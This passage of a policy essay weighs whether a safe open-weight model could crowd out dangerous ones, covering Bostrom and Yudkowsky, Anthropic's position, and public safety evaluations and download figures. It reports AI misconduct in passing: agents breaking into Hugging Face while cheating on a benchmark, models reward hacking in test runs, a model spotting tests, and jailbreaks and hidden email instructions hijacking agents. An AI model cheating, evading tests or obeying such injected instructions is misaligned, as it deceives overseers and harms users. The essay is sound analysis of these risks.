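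The plan also looks harder to carry out now than it did in 2023. Marks imagined open models staying about two years behind closed ones, so that defenders would have much stronger AI than attackers. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated the gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Open developers overtake each other every month or two, so a safe model could lose its lead during a 90-day wait before anyone can download it. Monitored API access during the wait would reduce this problem, but not for users who need to run the model themselves.

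### Safeguards, reputation and the cost of waiting

People who hold the conditional view reply to the crowding-out argument that a model whose safeguards can be removed is unsafe, even if it has a reputation for safety. A recent evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro gives them some support. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy commissioned by DeepSeek, found the August version much safer than the April one. But it warned that the improvements rest on safeguards that malicious users with enough technical skill can get round, as Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports.

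A model's good reputation could do harm if a business picks a derivative of the model and assumes that it behaves like the original. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

Still, the reply does little against the case for preventing accidents, since anyone who runs the model unmodified gets its good behaviour.

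Supporters of a safe default answer that waiting lets less careful developers supply the default model, an argument similar to Hedlin's about an American ban. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, a day ahead of schedule, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that open releases have continued despite speculation since early 2025 that the Chinese government would force its companies to close their models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes the adoption of these models as global and widespread. The argument is somewhat weaker now that DeepSeek, one of the main competitors, has also promised to hold back some models.

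A rough calculation shows how much the benefit of waiting depends on other developers. Suppose a safe model would prevent an amount A of accidental harm each month, while its modified versions would add an amount M of deliberate harm each month. Suppose also that someone else will publish an equally dangerous model in s months anyway. If the developer waits T months, the delay allows A × T of accidental harm that the model would have prevented, and it avoids deliberate harm equal to M times the shorter of T and s.

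With T = 12 and s = 2, waiting is worthwhile only if M is more than six times A. If every developer waits the full year, M only has to exceed A. If s is 2 but users would have left the safe model for a better one after three months, waiting gives up only 3A, so M has to be more than 1.5 times A. M is very hard to estimate, since most of it may come from a small chance of a catastrophe.

### What evidence would decide between them

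Independent attempts to remove a model's safeguards would help estimate M. If a skilled team with a realistic budget repeatedly failed, or succeeded only by ruining the model's useful abilities, the conditional view would give much less reason to oppose the release. If the team succeeded quickly, a release like Inkling's would still be defensible as long as the altered model couldn't do anything dangerous that existing open models couldn't.

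Competitors' behaviour would reveal s. DeepSeek's policy may provide a useful test if the company ever announces that it has held back an L2 or L3 model. If Moonshot or Z.ai then published something equally dangerous within weeks, that would be strong evidence against one developer waiting alone. If they also waited, the fear of losing default status to less careful developers would look exaggerated. Download figures from the same period would show whether users waited for the safer model, used it through an API or switched to something else.

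Developers could also measure how defenders use early access by comparing how many serious flaws organisations fix during a staged release and in similar periods without one. If defenders fix many more during a staged release, a few months' delay could prevent real harm even when a competitor is close behind. But if most systems stay unpatched, the delay loses the developer users and adds little protection.

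## The case that a safe default does not stop the dangerous few

Early access helps defenders prepare, and a popular safe model prevents accidents, but neither changes the aims of someone who wants to kill large numbers of people. Some critics think crowding out targets the wrong people. Most users a developer can win over with a better free model were never going to do anything terrible, while the few who might will look for a model that helps them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out much of the reasoning behind this objection, though neither was writing mainly about open-weight models. Bostrom wrote about people who want to cause destruction, and Yudkowsky about people who would cause it by building an AI they can't control.

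### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that physics had turned out differently and that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks civilisation would probably not survive this. His argument applies to any technology of the same kind:

1. At some point a technology makes mass destruction easy enough for individuals or small groups.
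2. States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every attempt in advance.
3. Human motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
4. If enough people can use the technology, some of them will belong to the residual.
5. The devastation of civilisation is then extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing such acts.

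He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

The third premise requires only a tiny chance that any given person would act, because there are so many people. Someone might act out of hatred, revenge or delusion, or to see what would happen. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. A cheap, pleasant chatbot won't stop people who would act even if they were certain to be caught.

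For AI, the first premise is easier to doubt. How easy an attack has to be to threaten civilisation depends on how much damage one attack does. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, and thinks most cities might well escape destruction. If the same team could produce a disease that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years. A language model can supply knowledge and planning, but its user still needs materials, equipment and some practical skill. Bostrom leaves open whether a technology this dangerous can be discovered, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none can.

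### Yudkowsky's ever weaker builders

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that if all the large developers held back together, they would only delay the spread of AI that could destroy the world, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. Yudkowsky notes that GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so each year it takes a smaller share of the world's computing power to build a given system. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. He also believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all intellectual work, would almost certainly kill everyone if built with current methods, so a single reckless builder would be enough to cause the disaster.

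He then argues that a harmless system doesn't protect anyone from a different, dangerous one. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but making a sponge won't prevent a rival lab from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that a careful developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His usual example is burning all GPUs, which he doesn't advocate but uses to show how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks any AI that powerful would be dangerous unless its developer had aligned it extremely well.

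A developer with money, chips and too much confidence could cause a catastrophe without intending to. A good free model might remove some people's reasons for training their own, but it would do little to discourage a company that wants to build a better model than anyone else has.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity. He thought this much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies. If he is right, careless builders are more likely than terrorists to cause the very worst outcomes.

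### Harm that adds up and harm from a single event

Accidents add up over many deployments, so the benefit of a safe default grows with its market share. Bostrom puts this kind of damage in a separate category, where a great many people each do something slightly harmful for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. His example is global warming, which would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive cars did so. Winning over most people solves most of a problem like this, and convenience is a good way to win them over.

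Where a single use can be catastrophic, what matters is whether any dangerous person remains outside the default. Suppose that without it, dangerous people would cause λ catastrophes a year on average, each independent of the others, and that the default stops a share s of those people. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then

1 − e^(−λ(1 − s))

Some invented values show how much depends on λ:

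| Expected catastrophes a year without the default (λ) | Default stops nobody | Default stops half | Default stops 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |

When catastrophe is easy to cause, as in the last row, stopping 95% of dangerous people barely lowers the risk. While catastrophe remains rare, the risk falls roughly in proportion to the number of people who give up, as it does with accidents. So the claim that one person is enough is fully convincing only for a technology much more dangerous than anything people have now.

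Bostrom doesn't know which row will apply, and he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. He assumes that the number of such people needed for devastation is about equally likely to fall in any of several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range spanning three orders of magnitude and 5% of one spanning six. On the same assumptions, stopping 95% of the residual would remove between 22% and 43% of the risk. This would be a large benefit, but smaller than the 76% of accidental harm that a default with a 95% share removed in the earlier example.

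The bigger problem for a safe default is that its market share is poor evidence of what share of dangerous users choose it. Suppose 100 million people use free models, 100 of them want to cause mass harm, and 95% of all users choose the default. If the 100 chose like everyone else, 95 of them would use the default, but they have a strong reason to choose differently, and all 100 could easily be among the 5 million who use something else. They could also download the default and train its refusals away, which would make its popularity irrelevant. Evidence about which models criminals use is therefore more useful here than any download count.

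### Anthropic's case against a ban

Anthropic has made the wrong-people argument about a different policy, a possible ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. American officials were reportedly considering such a ban in July 2026, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them.

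Amodei thinks open weights potentially carry more risk than closed ones because developers lose control of them, but he sees no point in a ban on business use, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The same reasoning counts against relying on a safe default, since every legitimate US business could adopt it without hindering any terrorists.

His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services, and no free model, however good, could displace it.

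Amodei supports tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. He doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails. If regulators blocked its release, the policy would in effect ban open models above some level of danger, but not all of them.

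He agreed with much of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter that Anthropic declined to sign, including what it said about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter was more cautious on the first point and said only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. He is especially worried about biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with America's emergency vaccine programme for COVID-19. He wants tests to settle the question before release.

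Anthropic sells closed models, so its position suits its business. A few days before the statement, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models and that critics suspected self-interest. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position, because OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models and both signed the letter, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

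### Waiting for a first small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes himself as neutral on open models. He considers them impossible to align permanently and probably unsustainable in the long run. But he expects this to become clear without a campaign, and doesn't think opponents should fight open models now.

His reason is that people hate to accept protective measures before a disaster has happened, but will accept almost any after a first small one. Alexander cites the attacks of September 11, COVID and the Hugging Face breach. On this view, campaigners should use their political capital on early action only where waiting for that first "foreshock" would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, since the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

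He thinks criminal hacking might cause billions of dollars of damage, but that governments would then panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He applies the same logic to bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero, and the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might kill two, and governments would act.

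Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short interval between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Governments would then get no warning. If attempts occur at a rate of *a* per year and the interval lasts *T* years, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*aT*). With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, that chance is about 61%. If AI increased the rate to four attempts a year, it would be about 2%. Alexander acknowledges the risk but expects attempts to become more frequent as they become more deadly, and thinks hacking alone will probably get people's attention.

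Open weights also can't be recalled once they are released. A ban after the first incident would stop new releases, but it wouldn't remove the model that made the incident possible or anything stronger released in the meantime. Alexander's plan therefore works only if governments act between the first visibly harmful model and the first catastrophic one, which may be a short time at the current pace of releases. A safe default could make this slightly harder, because if its refusals discouraged clumsy amateurs but not capable planners, it would prevent some of the small incidents that are supposed to serve as a warning.

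Alexander is more reassuring about Yudkowsky's builders. He notes that people who download a model today can use it but can't improve on it as a leading lab would. He would be more scared of a world where anyone with the weights could be "their own frontier lab". He also expects closed developers to stay about six months ahead, which would give them time to warn the public and prepare if open models became dangerous.

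### What supporters of a safe default can reply

Most foreseeable harm may come from carelessness, and the main incidents of 2026 fit this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark, without instructions from a human attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. These incidents show that AI can do serious damage without a malicious user, although they involved developers' own systems rather than free models used by the public.

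However, recent incidents are a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. An event with a 0.1% chance each year of killing ten million people would kill an average of 10,000 people a year, yet 99 decades out of 100 would pass without it. Supporters therefore can't conclude from a record full of accidents that accidents account for most of the expected harm.

They can also argue that widely used safe systems strengthen defence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed in 2024 that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can "check bad actors with less compute", as quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* This is plausible for cyberattacks, because a defender with more chips can search more code for flaws and fix them first. It is much less plausible for a pandemic, because extra chips can't shorten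 the time needed to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg later became more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Finally, every policy short of total control fails to cover some people, including a national ban or one developer's decision to wait. Bostrom thinks that one actor being more careful would do "basically nothing" against his apocalyptic residual. This is as much an objection to one developer waiting as it is to a safe default. The only general protection he finds is policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who prepares a mass attack. He pictures everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which software and officials monitor around the clock. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. He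 deliberately says almost nothing about the enormous downsides.

If only a system like that can stop everyone, it is unfair to reject a safe default for failing to do so. But supporters still have to show that releasing the model doesn't make things worse. Keeping a dangerous model private doesn't stop the worst people either, but it gives them nothing new, whereas a strong open model might give them a better tool than they had. Bostrom also lists partial protections that would work whichever model an attacker used, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. The better these protections work, the less a release adds to the danger from these people, and the more weight the accidents it prevents should carry.

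## Whether the most capable free models are now the safest

A safe default can prevent accidents only if the best free model is also safe. At the end of 2026, the most capable open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is at most partly safe. It almost always refuses when someone openly asks for help with an attack, but it is easy to manipulate. It is hard to say which of its rivals are safer, because evaluators have mostly run different tests on them and people mean different things by "safe".

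### What "safest" can mean

Someone who calls a model safe may have any of these properties in mind:

- It refuses harmful requests.
- It resists manipulation, both by users who phrase a request cleverly and by strangers who hide instructions in an email that an agent will read.
- It doesn't pursue goals that its user never wanted, for example by cheating on a task to get a better score (known as reward hacking).
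- It lacks dangerous knowledge and skills, so it couldn't help much even if it tried.
- It stays safe after someone modifies it.

Ordinary users rarely ask for anything terrible, so preventing accidents depends most on the model resisting manipulation and not cheating. For deliberate misuse, how often the model refuses matters less than what it can do after someone modifies it.

Whether GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks as safer depends on which property is used to judge safety. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models and answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models. But it also solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against an estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a model without dangerous skills, at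 least for hacking. It would probably also be the safer of the two if someone trained the refusals out of both, because GLM-5.2 would still be better at hacking.

Unless its developer intervenes, a model that gets better at programming and science usually also gets better at hacking and dangerous biology, which makes it harder for one model to be both the most capable and the safest. Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a product launch, but points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out.

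### The American government's evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. The Manhattan Institute's figures on jailbreaks (94% compliance against 8%) and hijacking come from this study and are for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

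CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader could reasonably suspect that the tests were meant to support that message.

Some of CAISI's later findings fit the message less well, which is a reason to trust its measurements more than the statements around them. CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. The May evaluation covered only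 capability and cost, not refusals or hijacking.

The assessment of GLM-5.2, released in July, covers safety in much more detail, with mixed results. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, and none worked on the model. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that an automated system had tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

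But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a known software flaw, it never refused. Security professionals do this work legitimately, so refusing would also have had a downside. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, although CAISI measured only whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was correct.

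CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without any filters, and the American ones through cloud services with their developers' filters switched on. This matches how people would typically use each kind of model, but makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from training. The American models were all closed (versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5), so the results are little help to someone choosing between Chinese and American open models.

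Less than a week later, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). British involvement makes the findings harder to dismiss as American marketing. On the simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. The new leading open model was therefore better at cyberattacks than the previous one, and its safeguards looked no stronger, at least on cyber tasks.

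A Just Security contributor counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and describes the models' safeguards as "consistently weak". That description fits the 2025 DeepSeek results well, but not GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The contributor also wants the United States to take direct action to degrade China's AI developers.

There may not be many more of these reports. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), by November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. That will make any future comparison of American and Chinese models harder to accept as neutral.

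### Private tests and the newest models

Most of the public safety evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore comes from private organisations. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they manipulated it. A tester who only asked directly would have called it one of the safest models available. This vulnerability also limits how much Moonshot can achieve by reducing the model's hacking ability, because attackers can still get whatever help the model is able to give.

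Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on December 1, publishes results for open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Its hijacking results suggest that the best free model doesn't yet prevent most accidents. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro in 64.7% of cases. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that they succeeded against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon in only 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks. If a free model were as resistant as Argon, people who switched to it from K3.1 Pro would avoid about 96% of successful hijackings under these test conditions (1 − 2.3/64.7). Another open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, did worse than K3.1 Pro, failing in 94.3% of cases.

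The models rank differently when tested for cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. iAfrica reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models also did very badly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of its runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Since Google also made the model that was hardest to hijack, a developer's reputation is a poor guide to any particular model.

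Chinese evidence is scarcer, and DeepSeek itself commissioned Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro.

Set side by side, the results for the leading open-weight models have large gaps, which the dashes mark:

| Model | Capability | Harmful requests | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 on the rebuilt Intelligence Index (October 2026) | Complied with 0.3% when asked directly, up to 99.4% when manipulated (Struppek and colleagues, November 2026) | Attacks succeeded in 64.7% of cases (Fakti.bg, December 2026) |
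| Kimi K3 | 32% on ExploitBench (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | Attempted cyberattacks in tests (same assessment) | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% on ExploitBench (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no exploit tasks (CAISI, July 2026) | No public attack succeeded (CAISI, July 2026) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About level with GPT-5 (CAISI, May 2026) | – | Probably easier to hijack than GLM-5.2 (CAISI, July 2026) |

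The capability scores are on three different scales. ExploitBench gives credit for each step towards a working attack on a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so it measures danger as much as usefulness. The hijacking results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 come from different attacks, so they don't prove that GLM-5.2 is safer, but the gap is large enough to make that likely.

GLM-5.2 has probably come closest to being both the most capable free model and the safest. It was the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June, and probably the hardest to hijack of those CAISI tested. Moonshot published the weights of the more capable Kimi K3 about six weeks later.

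### Few developers test modified versions

CAISI left every model's built-in safeguards in place, so none of its results for GLM-5.2 apply to a model that someone has altered. CAISI describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Developers can test altered versions better than CAISI can because they can do it before anyone else has the weights.

Developers of open-weight models seldom publish tests of modified versions. Casper and colleagues found none in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models, and gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. Thinking Machines has since reported doing the same for Inkling. Neither model is close to the open frontier today, so the developers that have published the most about modified versions don't make the most capable open models.

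Some developers publish no safety results. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI could find no results from the company on safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer that reports only refusal test results has an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on those tests.

The tests are also not standardized. Results can depend on the attacker's training data, the training settings and the kind of modification. Some researchers measure the attacker's effort in training steps, others in computing power or tokens. If one developer said its safeguards survived a thousand steps and another said its safeguards survived a hundred dollars' worth of computing, a user could not compare the two claims.

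### What a trusted ranking would need

Gray Swan currently provides the closest thing to a shared ranking. Its co-founder Zico Kolter argues that anyone who hosts an open-weight model needs to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in", and he hopes that public scores will start a "race to the top". That would require scores that users can trust and understand.

Comparing attack success rates across tests can mislead because the tests may measure success differently. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest in November, 11.4% of individual attempts against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded, whereas the 94.3% from the hijacking benchmark allows up to 15 attacks. If attempts were independent, an 11.4% success rate would give an attacker a 1 − (1 − 0.114)¹⁵ ≈ 84% chance of at least one success in 15 tries. Small samples add uncertainty. If a model complied with three of CAISI's 30 malicious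 requests, its true rate for requests of that kind could plausibly be between 2% and 27%.

A ranking would also need to specify what its evaluators ran. Anzen Research's independent audit of Kimi K3 found that rates of misaligned behaviour changed several-fold between two configurations of the same model. Some of the audit's refusal results reflected the hosting company's filters rather than the model. People who download the weights need results without those filters, and people who use a hosted copy need results for that service.

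Anzen also found that Kimi K3 almost always recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and adding more questions doesn't fix this if they all look like test questions. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. A second evaluator with access to the questions could repeat a sample of the tests.

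Gray Swan (2026) funds its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. However, it also does private evaluations for AI labs, and it developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Nvidia's poor results suggest that this hasn't biased the ranking much in its favour, but whoever ran a ranking that steered millions of users would face more pressure.

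Finally, the ranking would have to score each kind of safety separately, including how much effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards. A company that wants an agent to read its email and a government worried about biological weapons could reasonably choose different models, and a single average would hide the scores each one needs. The scores would also have to appear within days of each release, because at the current pace most people may have already replaced a model by the time a careful two-month evaluation is finished.

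## What people choose when they can download, modify or train a model

Some users switch models within weeks of a better release, but others keep one for years because it works and their software depends on it. For a safe model to become the default and remain so, people would have to leave the models they use now, then stay with the safe one when a slightly better but less safe model came out.

### How defaults influence people

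A default is the option people get if they do nothing, such as a pension plan that enrols new employees unless they opt out. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default had an effect of d = 0.68, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By the usual conversion, this would raise the share of people who end up with an option from 50% to about 77%. The results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or saw the default option as something they already had.

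A programmer has to find an open-weight model, download it and build it into something, and can compare scores and prices first. Since nobody gets such a model by doing nothing, a safe one can be a default only in a loose sense, and the 77% figure doesn't apply to it.

Defaults and recommendations still influence these choices, but more weakly. A company that has adapted its prompts, tests and hardware to a model keeps using it unless it decides to switch. A tutorial or software tool that uses a particular model works as a recommendation. People who use an app built on an open model get a true default, because the app's maker has already chosen the model for them.

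Coding agents may soon make more of these choices. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's August report, describes agents that fetch models directly from the site. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, accounted for 68% of this traffic in April, 6% in May and 44% in July. If programmers let their agents pick the model, a few companies that make agents could influence a very large number of choices.

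### What a download count measures

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is the most careful study of language models. It tracks about 1,500 prominent open models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026, leaving out image generators and other models that don't write text. It also covers which models people fine-tune and the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models.

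Hugging Face counts a download whenever someone's software requests a model's files. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* notes that one person or one automated test can produce many downloads, and that a download doesn't prove anyone used the model. The count can also understate use, because a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Lambert and Brand add that the count excludes downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, but they trust the broad trends because their other measures of use show the same ones.

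Estimates of download share can vary greatly depending on what researchers include. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford analysis in which Chinese developers had 17% of all downloads in the year to August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over a slightly later year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a share of over 44% for popular new models in 2025. These figures could all be correct, but a claim that some model has a 40% share means little unless readers know which downloads were counted.

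*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, covers 851,000 models and 97.6% of all downloads on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Industry's share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%, according to Hugging Face's summary of the study. Many of these independents compress or adapt a company's model and upload the result. A developer that wants its safe model to be the default therefore needs independents to pass it on without damaging it.

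### A few old and small models

According to Hugging Face's March report, about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each, and the top 200, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. By August the site had 2.96 million public models, and The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of them, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

The August report also found that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and that 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. This is weaker evidence of loyalty to old models than it seems, because many of the most downloaded models do a different job from a chatbot. The AI Wire gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which people's software downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It converts sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. It can't hold a conversation or help with an attack,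 so its popularity is little guide to how people choose between Kimi and GLM.

Lambert and Brand's figures for language models alone are more useful. These were the most downloaded models of each size on May 23, 2026:

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads | Year of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 2025 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 207 million | 2025 |
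| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152 million | 2024 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68 million | 2025 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22 million | 2024 |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 38 million | 2025 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 million | 2025 |

None of these came out in 2026 either, although download totals favour older models because they have been available for longer. The two Llama models were almost two years old by then, and better models of both sizes were available.

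Small models also get most of the downloads. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75%. Across all Hugging Face models of known size, those with under a billion parameters have taken 83% of downloads to date and those with over 100 billion only 1% (华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, 2026).

Small models get more downloads partly because automated tests tend to use them and partly because there are so many of them. When Hugging Face adjusted for the number of models of each size, the typical popular model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as one with over 100 billion. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users have switched to much larger models, while the rest carry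 on as before.

The large models matter more for safety than their 1% share suggests, because they are much better at hacking and long tasks, and a single downloaded copy may serve a whole company. But ordinary accidents can also happen with an 8-billion-parameter model that someone has connected to their email. If a developer released only a very large safe model, most people who run models on their own computers would have no safe model they could use.

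### How Qwen became the usual choice

Alibaba offers a model for almost every machine. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million downloads of its Qwen family by March 2026, almost half of the downloads they tracked, against 476 million for Meta's Llama. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, but Qwen3.5 launched that month, and somewhat above 40% is a safer estimate for the preceding months.

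Alibaba's own numbers are much higher. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports over 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. That would be about 500 million a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand counted in February. Their list excludes some kinds of model and Qwen's downloads were growing quickly, which may explain part of the difference.

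Counts of Qwen's derivatives also disagree:

| Counted by | Date | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | Over 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen" |
| Hugging Face | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | Over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face | November 2026 | Over 170,000 |

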